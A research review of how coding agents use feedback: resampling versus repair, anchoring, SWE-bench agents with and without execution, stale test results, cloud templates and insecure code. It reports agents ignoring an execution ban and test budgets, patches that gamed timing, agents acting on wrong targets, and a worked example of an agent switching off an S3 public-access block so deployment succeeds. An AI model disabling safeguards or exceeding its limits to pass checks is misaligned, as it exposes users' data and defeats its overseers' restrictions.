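A month later, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reported a similar penalty and measured a likely cause. Verma gave 378 short Python problems to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models. Each model attempted every problem once, then retried each one it had failed up to eight times. The placebo here was the failed program with a bare notice that it was incorrect. In the reflection condition, the model also had to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

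| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Resampling | Program and placebo | Program and test results | Program, test results and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Compared with a single attempt, test results raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points, while resampling raised it by 18.3 points with half as much generated text. The placebo did significantly worse than resampling for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters no condition differed significantly from resampling. Real test results never did significantly better than the placebo, even though they included inputs from the tests used for scoring, which should have given them an advantage.

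Verma attributes the penalty to *anchoring*: a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it slightly instead of reconsidering the approach. When the models saw their previous program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% under resampling. Adding two solved examples from other problems made no significant difference, so extra code in the prompt does not seem harmful in itself. This also makes prompt length a less likely explanation of İşcan's result.

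Anchoring was about equally strong at all three sizes, but it hurt the largest model least. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. Results from DeepSeek-Coder, another developer's model family, fit this account. Seeing the failed program with a placebo lowered the success rate of its 1.3-billion-parameter model by 13.8 points and that of its 6.7-billion-parameter model by 4.5. The smaller model had solved 20% of the problems at the first attempt and the larger one 61%. Across six configurations of the two families, initial accuracy predicted the penalty with a correlation of 0.96.

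Part of this trend arises because a model that solves more problems at first has fewer left to retry, so a penalty averaged over all problems shrinks even if retries are just as badly affected. Dividing each penalty by the share of problems the model had failed gives a loss of about 17 per 100 failed problems for the smallest DeepSeek model and 7 for the largest Qwen model. After this correction, the penalty still falls, but by a factor of less than three instead of seven.

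İşcan and Verma disagree about whether the content of test results helps. İşcan's models were smaller and had already failed each problem eight times, and either difference could explain the disagreement. İşcan's positive result may also have been partly luck, because it held up poorly in the later samples.

Anchoring may help explain why repeated repair soon stops working. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, studied 18 models and described the effectiveness of repair attempt t by the curve

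E(t) = E₀e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ the rate of decay. Most models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Adnan and Kuhn found that clearing the conversation at a well-chosen point, and starting again from the problem alone, could restore some of it.

However, models fix the easiest failures first, which leaves harder problems for later attempts. Resampling has diminishing returns for the same reason, so a falling curve does not by itself show that the model is stuck on its old code. In Verma's experiment, roughly half of the total gain came within the first two retries, regardless of what the model was shown.

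### Programs for a robot arm

In robot control, feedback worked better than resampling, though apparently not because it described the failure. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write Python programs to make a simulated robot arm lift a cube or stack one cube on another. The programs called functions that moved the arm, opened or closed the gripper and reported where objects were.

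In their main experiment, Aphale and Singh allowed up to five retries for each of 252 failed programs. The simulator reset the scene before every retry. Except in the editing condition, the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

After each failure, a set of rules assigned one of 14 labels, such as a failed grasp, and a lookup table matched the label to short instructions the researchers had written in advance. For example, if the robot had lifted the cube and then let go, the next prompt included an instruction not to open the gripper after lifting. In other conditions, the model received instructions for a different failure, or the same instructions every time for a given task.

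| What the retry prompt added | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Instructions for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different failure | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1% |
| Nothing (resampling) | 68.3% |
| A second copy of the rules in the documentation | 61.1% |
| Instructions for the actual failure, and the old program to edit | 21.4% |

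Instructions matched to the failure recovered 17.1 percentage points more than resampling (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 24.2). There was no detectable difference between matched and mismatched instructions. The interval for matched minus mismatched was −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a modest benefit from matching is still possible.

The mismatched instructions were still relevant, because they came from other failures at the same task and, where possible, from programs that had got about as far. To lift a cube, a program has to move the gripper to it, close the gripper around it, raise it and keep hold. A new program can fail at any of these steps, not just the one where the last program failed, so advice about any of them may help. The model also could not see the old program, so it could not look for the reported fault in the code. The instructions probably helped by reminding it how to do the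 task.

Most of the information was not new. The documentation in every prompt already included the instruction to keep holding a lifted object, so the model dropped the cube because of faulty inference, not missing information. Repeating the documentation did not help, but adding a few short instructions on likely mistakes did.

Editing the old program did far worse than writing a new one (21.4% against 85.3%), even with matched instructions. This is the result we would expect from anchoring, and in earlier runs Aphale and Singh had found that edited programs changed less than fresh ones. But the editing prompt was also worded differently, as a request to revise the previous program, and they could not tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

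Advice that does not depend on the failure could go in the first prompt. Aphale and Singh tested this separately on 700 new scenes. A prompt with the fixed instructions raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, the model solved 92.4% of the scenes with this prompt, compared with 89.6% when it received matched instructions after each failure and 73.1% with resampling. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant. The prompt with the fixed instructions also differed in its general wording, so the instructions may not account for all of the first-attempt improvement.

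A further evaluation covered 354 failures by the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on four tasks. Matched instructions beat resampling by 18.1 points. They also beat feedback from other attempts at the same task, but only by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The same instructions can be harmful on another task. In a test with 40 failures, the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the instructions for a failed grasp said to grip an object at its centre. Matched instructions recovered 82.5% of these failures, while resampling recovered 97.5%. The robot experiments show that good advice about a task helps, but somebody has to write it and it has to fit the task.

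### Larger models

Aphale and Singh also tried a model with 32 billion parameters. It lifted the cube on the first attempt in all 80 scenes. In stacking, it failed 55 times at first, and matched instructions and resampling both recovered the same 52. This left so little room for improvement that the result is almost no evidence of which method suits large models.

In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) tested larger models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems that are harder and leave more room for improvement. They compared writing three fresh programs with writing one draft and repairing it up to twice. Either way, they submitted one program for final scoring. They ran both methods with and without prompts that asked for intermediate reasoning, such as a description of the solution before the code.

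| Model | Fresh attempts | Repair | Fresh attempts with reasoning | Repair with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 27.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 32.9% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% |

Without the reasoning prompts, repair helped both Llama models slightly and made GPT-4o worse. With them, repair helped all three, including the largest Llama model by 8.3 points. A failed test may help a model more if it reasons about the failure before writing code, which would fit Olausson and colleagues' evidence that diagnosis is the weak point in repair.

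These figures may overstate the advantage of repair. Zheng and colleagues ran this comparison at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. Fresh attempts then resemble one another and lose much of their advantage. At a higher temperature, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.1% with either method when it had no reasoning prompts. With reasoning prompts, it scored 27.7% with repair and 26.4% with fresh attempts.

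Zheng and colleagues also found that more detailed feedback made successive programs more alike. They suggest this helps when the bug is small and hurts when the problem needs a different approach. *RLEF* (2024) reports similarly mixed results for GPT-4o with three attempts. Fresh attempts did better on CodeContests, 25.3% against 24.3%, and on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, while repair did better on an extended version of MBPP.

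GPT-4o and the largest Llama model date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models behind coding agents in late 2026. Verma's trend suggests that these newer models should lose little by seeing their failed code, but it does not show that they would gain, since it had only reached a tie at 7 billion parameters. The results with reasoning prompts are a better reason to expect a gain, because current models reason at length before they write code. Current models also fail less often, so an equal-budget comparison would need problems that they still often get wrong.

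The choice of problems also matters for a reason unrelated to model size. The prompts in these experiments mostly contain what the model needs to write a correct program, so a fresh attempt can succeed. But suppose a program fails because a company's server expects dates in an unusual format that the model has not seen. If there are ten equally plausible formats and the model picks one at random each time, five fresh attempts have a 41% chance of including the right one. An error message that states the expected format lets the model fix the program on the next try.

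Resampling also requires each attempt to start from the same state. Aphale and Singh reset the scene before every retry, and a short Python function normally changes nothing outside the test. But if a script stops halfway through converting a live database, it has already changed some of the records, and a new script written for the original database could convert them again. The agent has to find out what the failed script changed before trying again.

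## Bug-fixing agents allowed or forbidden to run code

Most of the repair experiments above used short, self-contained programs. An established software project may have thousands of files, and a fault can be far from where its symptoms appear. Coding agents usually run the project's code many times while fixing such bugs. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same bugs with and without permission to run code, and found little difference in how many they fixed.

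### How often agents run tests

Lin and colleagues began with 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent the text of a report and a copy of the project from before the fix. The official evaluation then applies the agent's changes to a clean copy and runs its own tests. The records cover four agents and twelve language models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

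The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. GPT-5.2 ran them 2.0 times in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, while Claude Sonnet 4 ran them 18.7 times in OpenHands, a more elaborate one. Test runs late in an attempt succeeded more often than early ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the success rate rose from 42% in the first third of the attempt to 72% in the last. The agents may have learned from their failures, but the rate would also rise if they started with test runs that reproduced the bug, which should fail, and finished with ones that confirmed a fix. These records can't show how the agents would have done without running anything.

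### Five levels of access

Lin and colleagues used 200 tasks, the first 100 from each of two standard subsets, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted every task once at each of five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

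At the lowest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the software the project needs. The agent could still search and read files. The three middle levels allowed one test run, three test runs, or unlimited runs with a reminder that each run has a cost. At the highest level, the agent could run anything.

| Agent and subset | Solved without execution | Solved with free execution | Tokens saved by forbidding it | Time saved |
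|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% | 26% | 43% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% | 68% | 67% |

Across the four rows for the commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the solve rate was on average 1.25 percentage points higher when the agents could run code freely than when they were forbidden to run it. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

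Claude Code used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) when it could not run code, and its average time per task on Verified fell from about 21 minutes to under 10. Codex saved much less, because it used over 400,000 tokens per task even without running anything. Forbidding execution also spares a company from maintaining a test environment for every project, with the right version of the language and every library.

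If the three extra tasks on Verified reflect a real difference, Claude Code used about 3.5 million extra tokens for each of them. That may still be worthwhile if the alternative is an engineer spending an afternoon on a wrong patch.

The results with a budget are hard to interpret because the agents often ignored it. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code attempted about six per task and OpenCode 11 to 13. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing unused budget as a wasted opportunity. OpenCode did best with this budget, solving 14% of the tasks on Lite and 17% on Verified. Lin and colleagues suggest that free execution filled its limited context with test output. This explanation is doubtful, because OpenCode attempted about as many runs with the budget as without it, and used more tokens with the budget on Lite.

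### Why running code changed so little

Agents often run code before their first edit to reproduce the bug and find its source. Lin and colleagues checked whether each agent edited at least one of the files that the real fix changed. In tasks solved both with and without execution, the commercial agents did so 96–99% of the time in either condition, which is almost guaranteed because a patch to the wrong file rarely works. The tasks that failed in both conditions are more informative. In those tasks, Claude Code edited a correct file in 86% of cases with execution and 85% without, and Codex did so in 91% and 89%.

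The bug reports probably help explain this. Someone has already run the program, seen it misbehave and described what happened, so the agent starts with a person's observation of the bug.

The commercial agents also made only one edit in 54–66% of attempts, depending on the agent and whether it could run code. If that edit was right, running tests could only confirm it.

When a patch was wrong, the agent's own tests often failed to reveal the problem. Claude Code tested its changes in 80 of the tasks where the official evaluation rejected its patch, and it saw at least one successful run in 65 of them (81%). Codex saw one in all 52 of its such tasks. OpenCode saw one in only 10 of 90, so it usually had some sign that its patch did not work but couldn't repair it.

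The 81–100% range for the commercial agents counts any successful run after the first edit, including runs of unrelated tests or of an earlier version of the patch, so it does not show that they finished all these tasks believing their patch was right. The exact share for Claude Code is also uncertain, because the paper gives two different counts (58 and 84) of the tasks the agent failed both with and without execution.

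### A test that repeats the mistake

Suppose a bug report asks for long titles on a website to be "cut to 10 characters, with three dots at the end". The titles have to fit a narrow column, so the user wants the dots to count towards the ten. The agent assumes that they come on top and writes

`def shorten(t): return t if len(t) <= 10 else t[:10] + "..."`

It then tests the function with

`assert shorten("Introduction") == "Introducti..."`

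The `assert` line stops with an error unless the two sides are equal. They are equal, so the test passes. But the patch fails the official test, which expects `"Introdu..."`, ten characters including the dots.

The agent's test provides *grounded feedback*, meaning the result depends on what the code does. But the agent based the expected answer on its own reading of the report. The test would pass whichever way the user wanted to count the dots, so passing doesn't show which reading is right. The agent might find out by checking the column's width or an existing test, or by asking the user.

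Agents often write tests of this kind. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the test files that agents created while working on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the five models whose files they analysed, 52–60% of the assertions required one exact value. The files contained even more lines that printed what the program had computed. Printed values can help where an assertion with the wrong expected value would not, because seeing an unexpected value may make the agent reconsider.

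Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts to encourage or discourage new test files. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 created them in 2.4% of tasks and solved 359 of 500. When the prompt asked for test files, it created them in nearly every task and again solved 359. When the prompt discouraged them, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, while DeepSeek v3.2 used 33% fewer input tokens and solved nine fewer tasks. None of these changes in the number of tasks solved was significant. The agents could still run existing tests and short checks in every condition, so the experiment measures the value of writing test files rather than of running code.

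### How much the result can support

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. With Claude Code on Verified, nine tasks succeeded only with execution and six only without it. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of execution, calculated with a standard approximation, is about −5 to +11 percentage points. Pooling the four commercial comparisons narrows it to roughly −2 to +4, although this treats the two agents' results on the same task as independent.

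Lin and colleagues also formally tested whether each difference was smaller than five points in either direction. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely for bugs like these, but a benefit of three or four points is still possible and would matter to a company with thousands of bugs.

A small average effect could also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Across all three agents, 29 attempts succeeded only with execution and 24 only without it. Lin and colleagues infer that execution helps on some bugs and hurts on others. But agents' results vary from run to run, and one attempt per condition can't separate such effects from chance. In the test-writing experiment, GPT-5.2 newly solved 27 tasks and newly failed 27 others, leaving its total unchanged, and those differences could also be due to chance.

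The agents also did not fully obey the ban. Under it, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five when it was free to run code. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with a harness that blocked test commands. Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% with free execution, so forbidden test runs do not explain why the difference was small.

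The bugs and their fixes are public, so a model may remember a fix from its training and have less need to test it. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code's patches with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases, and Codex's in 1%, so the models were not usually reproducing a memorized fix. But a model can remember which file was at fault, or the idea behind a fix, and still write different code each time.

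They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But Verified is a subset of the older SWE-bench, so the model could still have seen the fixes during training. Its success rates of 6–14% are also too low to show much about whether execution helps. An experiment on private code would be a better test.

The sample had few complicated bugs, for which execution might matter more. Only 13 of the Verified tasks needed changes in four or more places. Claude Code solved six of these without execution and three with it, which is weak evidence in either direction. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may need even less help with bugs of this size, but people give them larger and less familiar jobs.

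### Unfamiliar languages

Running code seems to matter more when the model doesn't know the language well. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 155 short problems in Cangjie, a programming language first released in 2024. Qwen3-Max solved 7.7% without help. With tools for searching the manual, running code and submitting solutions to public tests, it solved 73.5%. When it could only search the manual, it solved 53.5%.

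Removing the main search tool caused the same 20-point loss. Both tools supply facts about Cangjie that are missing from the model's training. Some of the loss from removing execution may also have occurred because the agent could no longer retry after a failed submission.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents run code 3, 5, 15 or 30 times per problem, or without limit. One of the languages they tested was Brainfuck, which has only eight symbols and needs a long sequence of them even to print a number. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more Brainfuck problems as the limit rose, reaching 64 of 80 with unlimited runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 4 of 80 regardless of the limit, although the two models are only about six points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

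Opus instead wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, ran that code and corrected the generators. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a written description of this strategy, but it barely helped. Working Python code for building such generators raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7.

A Brainfuck program and its input completely determine the output, so many of these mistakes are errors of inference. But tracing thousands of symbols by hand is laborious and unreliable, while running the program takes a moment. Running code can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent already has all the information it needs.

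### Slow programs and longer jobs

A program's running time is hard to predict from its source code because it depends on compiled libraries and the processor. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 speed up code in established Python projects. Their harness ran a profiler, which measures how much time the program spends in each function. After each submission, the harness also ran the relevant tests and timed the program, then prompted the agent to improve its patch. The agent could submit up to five times.

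Deng and colleagues counted a patch as successful if it passed the official tests and achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, after excluding patches that gamed the timing. They used the benchmarks GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks).

| Feedback after each submission | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenHands) | 19.6% | 26% |
| Timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
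| Timing and profile | 34.4% | 57% |
| Timing, profile and tests | 39.2% | 74% |

OpenHands could run code too, so the table suggests that the choice of measurements matters, rather than showing whether running code helps. In one task, the agent had to speed up text replacement in the numerical library NumPy. Its first two patches made the program 1.4 and 2.4 times as fast. The profiles showed that NumPy was still spending a lot of time handling individual items, so the agent wrote a dedicated routine in C, a lower-level language, and the next patch made the program 5.6 times as fast.

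When the agent was given instructions for using a profiler and left to decide when to use it, it scored only 16.7% on GSO and 44% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The harness's automatic measurements apparently helped more than access to the profiler.

The full feedback also beat resampling. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and used the official evaluation to choose the best patch, which reached 26.5% on GSO and 68% on SWE-fficiency-Lite at more than twice the cost of their method. The two methods used different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, this is stronger evidence that showing a model its results helps than the experiments with small models were.

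There is less evidence on longer jobs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark of 20 large tasks on which attempts average 27.2 million tokens, well over 100 times what Claude Code used per task in the bug-fixing experiment. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. The benchmark does not compare agents that can run code with agents that cannot, but it shows that the longest work people now give to agents is much longer than a 20-minute bug fix. On longer jobs, an agent is also more likely to rely on a test result from before its latest changes.

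### Test results for an older version

If an agent edits code after testing it, the test result may no longer hold, but it stays in the prompt. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured the harm this can do.

One experiment used 27 short Python problems, each with one wrong and one correct program saved in advance. Two Qwen2.5 models received the correct program and one of several kinds of feedback, and were allowed to leave the program unchanged. One kind of feedback was an outdated report that listed the wrong program's failures as if they were current. Another was neutral text of the same length as the report. In each condition, each model made five attempts per problem, or 135 attempts per model.

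| Feedback on a correct program | Broken by the 7-billion-parameter model, of 135 | Broken by the 14-billion-parameter model, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 5 | 4 |
| A note that no results were available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated test results | 12 | 34 |

The larger model broke 25% of the correct programs after an outdated report and 3% after a current one, a statistically significant difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 37). The false report may not account for all of this difference, because the current report showed that the program passed, which is a good reason to leave it alone. The model broke 13% of the programs after reading neutral text, which provided no such reason. The difference between the outdated report and neutral text was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the smaller model, none of the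 differences was significant.

One program encoded a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The wrong version moved letters by 12 and the correct version by 4. Given the correct version and an old report about the wrong one, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were right, but the program output it described came from the code that had since been replaced.

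Gao and colleagues propose attaching a *hash* of the code to every test result. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. If the hash on a result doesn't match the current code, the harness withholds the result or runs the test again. They tested this rule with the smaller model, together with two other rules. The harness accepted a change only if it passed a further set of tests, and it kept a copy of the last version that had passed.

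The model broke 13 of 135 initially correct programs without these safeguards and none with them. It repaired 100 of 135 initially incorrect programs without the safeguards and 93 with them. With the safeguards, the number of correct programs it finished and submitted fell from 219 to 211 of 270, and the result did not meet the standard that Gao and colleagues had set in advance for limiting this drop. All 13 breakages came from three problems, so the benefit of the safeguards is also uncertain. The experiment tested the three rules together, so it cannot show how much the hash contributed.

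A trial on 24 bugs from real projects was inconclusive because the agents, with four different models, completed only between 4 and 12 of 288 attempts. Gao and colleagues also released StateSeal, a program that enforces these rules around an existing agent. It passed all 35 of its tests with deliberately introduced faults, such as reused results. These tests show that it applies the rules, but they don't show that agents fix more bugs with it.

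Tracking which results are still valid could also reduce how often agents need to rerun commands. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ledger, which records what an agent has observed, changed and attempted. Before each step, Ledger adds a summary of this record to the prompt. If the agent proposes a command whose earlier result still holds, Ledger returns that result instead of running the command again.

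It is hard to know everything a result depends on. If a test reads from a database and a colleague changes the data, the code's hash stays the same but the old result may be wrong.

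## Cloud configurations: learning that a deployment succeeded

Many companies rent servers, storage and networks from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). With *infrastructure as code*, an engineer declares these resources in a text file, often called a template, instead of setting them up by hand on the provider's website. The file might declare two servers, a private network between them and a list of who may log in. A tool sends these declarations to the provider, which creates the resources. One such tool, Terraform, works with many providers, while CloudFormation is AWS's own.

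Running a short Python function shows its result almost at once. A cloud template takes effect on the provider's computers, and some of its effects appear long after the message that the deployment succeeded. A limit of two servers may cause no trouble until the busiest day of the year. An oversized database shows up in the monthly bill. If a permission is too broad, the first sign may be a stranger downloading the company's files.

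### What each check can reveal

Engineers can check a template in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Missing brackets, settings that don't exist | Whether the provider will accept the values |
| Plan | Which resources the tool would create, change or delete | Refusals that occur only during creation |
| Deployment | Whether the provider creates everything | Whether the user wanted this |
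| Load test | Slowness and failures under heavy traffic | Excessive permissions |
| Security scan | Settings that break a known rule | Faults that no rule covers or that arise only in operation |

Passing one check does not reliably predict passing the next. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of valid files, 85.3%, but Terraform could produce a plan for only 73.1% of those files, the lowest share among the seven models. WizardCoder-33B, an older open model, wrote valid files 77.8% of the time, but none of those files passed every rule in the security scanner Checkov.

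Some errors appear only at deployment. For example, a template may set up a new server from a disk image that AWS has withdrawn. The template's syntax is valid, but a model trained before the withdrawal lacks the information needed to avoid the error.

### Deployment as feedback

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, measured how often models could produce a working deployment when shown the errors. Their benchmark has 153 CloudFormation tasks covering 58 AWS services. Their harness, IaCGen, checks a template's formatting and then its CloudFormation syntax before deploying it to a real AWS account. They chose CloudFormation partly because it groups the resources it creates, so the harness can delete them together and start the next trial with an empty account.

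If a template fails a check, the model revises it with the whole conversation in its prompt. At each stage, the first two messages identify only the failed check, and up to four more include the full error message.

| Model | Deployed at first attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
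| GPT-o3-mini | 20.8% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 53.6% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.2% |

The average rose from 24.6% to 74.8%. Zhang and colleagues also report rates above 90% for all six models and 98% for the Claude models, but for those results the models had up to 25 attempts and received explicit corrections from a cloud engineer who could consult a working template.

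The study did not compare the loop with fresh attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, 15 independent attempts with a 24.6% chance of success each would solve about 99% of them. The tasks varied a lot in difficulty (only 12.8% of the hardest group deployed at first), so the real figure would be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The error messages probably helped. Depending on the model, 28–51% of tasks succeeded after a full error message and 5–18% after a message that only named the failed check. However, the full messages came later, and the models had more attempts with them.

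The returns also diminish, with the average rising by only about four points between the tenth and fifteenth attempts. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024), in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, had already found that each round of errors and warnings helped less than the one before, until the gains stopped.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the final templates did what the user wanted. For 51 randomly chosen tasks, a cloud engineer listed the resources and settings each template needed. On average, 58.8% of the templates had all the resources, 40.5% had all the settings, and 25.2% had both. Of the deployable templates to which Checkov's rules applied, 8.4% passed every rule.

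The security problem may be less serious than the figure suggests. On average, the templates passed 75.3% of the individual checks. A template with that chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass all nine only 8% of the time. A failed check also doesn't necessarily expose anything. In the experiment by Vargas and colleagues, the two most common Checkov failures were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region. *Compared to What?* (2026) also argues that such counts mean little unless researchers run the same scanner on templates written by people.

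The 25.2% for intent is harder to explain away, although some templates may have failed because the request left a setting open.

### Why the other scores can stay low

The loop stops as soon as the template deploys. Until then, each error message gives the model a reason to remove an obstacle to deployment, but no new information about anything else. Its edits may incidentally move the template closer to what the user wanted or further from it. Zhang and colleagues scored intent and security only after the loop ended, so their results can't show which happened more often.

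The most common error in their experiment, 14.7% of the total, was a parameter with no value. Models sometimes left a value blank on purpose because the request had not supplied it, as with the email address for a system's alerts. This is sensible, but it makes the deployment fail. A model that invents an address can avoid the error, but then nobody receives the alerts.

The same pressure can remove a safeguard. Suppose a user wants storage for monthly customer reports, which the company's web server will read. The agent writes a template with an S3 bucket (AWS's container for files) and a policy that lets everyone read it. AWS blocks public policies on new buckets by default, so the deployment fails with an access error. The agent responds by switching off the block:

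```
Resources:
  Reports:
    Type: AWS::S3::Bucket
    Properties:
      PublicAccessBlockConfiguration:
        BlockPublicPolicy: false
        RestrictPublicBuckets: false
  ReportsPolicy:
    Type: AWS::S3::BucketPolicy
    Properties:
      Bucket: !Ref Reports
      PolicyDocument:
        Statement:
          - Effect: Allow
            Principal: "*"
            Action: s3:GetObject
            Resource: !Sub "${Reports.Arn}/*"
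```

The template now deploys without errors, unless the company has also blocked public access for its whole account. The web server can read the reports, so a test of that function passes. But `Principal: "*"` means everyone, so anyone who guesses a file's address can read it too, and names like `2026-11.pdf` are easy to guess.

Rereading the template could have caught this error of inference, because the template gives everyone permission to read the files. A better test could also have caught it, by requesting a report without logging in and checking that access is denied. A successful deployment reveals neither problem. The same template would be suitable for pictures on a public website, so whether it contains an error depends on what the user wants to store.

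### Software that works but is insecure

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. Human programmers had once written each feature with a security flaw and later fixed it. The requests described what the feature should do but did not mention the flaw. Agents could run their code and revise it.

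SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code more often than the other agents. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one, the agent wrote a password check that gave the right answers but returned early for certain accounts, which let an attacker find out which usernames existed by timing the responses. Ordinary functional tests don't detect this flaw because they don't measure response time.

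Zhao and colleagues also tried naming the relevant type of weakness in advance. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose only to 15.1%, while the share that were functional fell slightly, to 55.4%.

Newer agents write working code far more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6–91.3% of the tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4–25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on this joint measure. The agents could build, run and test their code, but taking more turns did not make it more secure.

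Both benchmarks use places in code where people had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder cases, so these rates should not be applied to all code that agents write. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both functional and secure 92.1% of the time on CWEval, a set of much shorter tasks. The system used in the paper looks up weaknesses relevant to the task, writes a functional test and a security test, and shows the model the failures.

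*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in every model family it studied, the newest models wrote more code that was both plausible and secure than the first ones did. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially helped three recent agents when they wrote web backends from scratch. But it also found that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, and most commercial software is not written from scratch.

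### Requests that do not say enough

An operation can also succeed on the wrong object. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and there are three old branches, deleting any of them produces the same success message.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 operations tasks, such as deleting a branch, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 versions of its request, making 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one, while the environment and the correct action stay the same. A program compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary.

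| Agent and model | Did only the right thing | Wrong target or excessive action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

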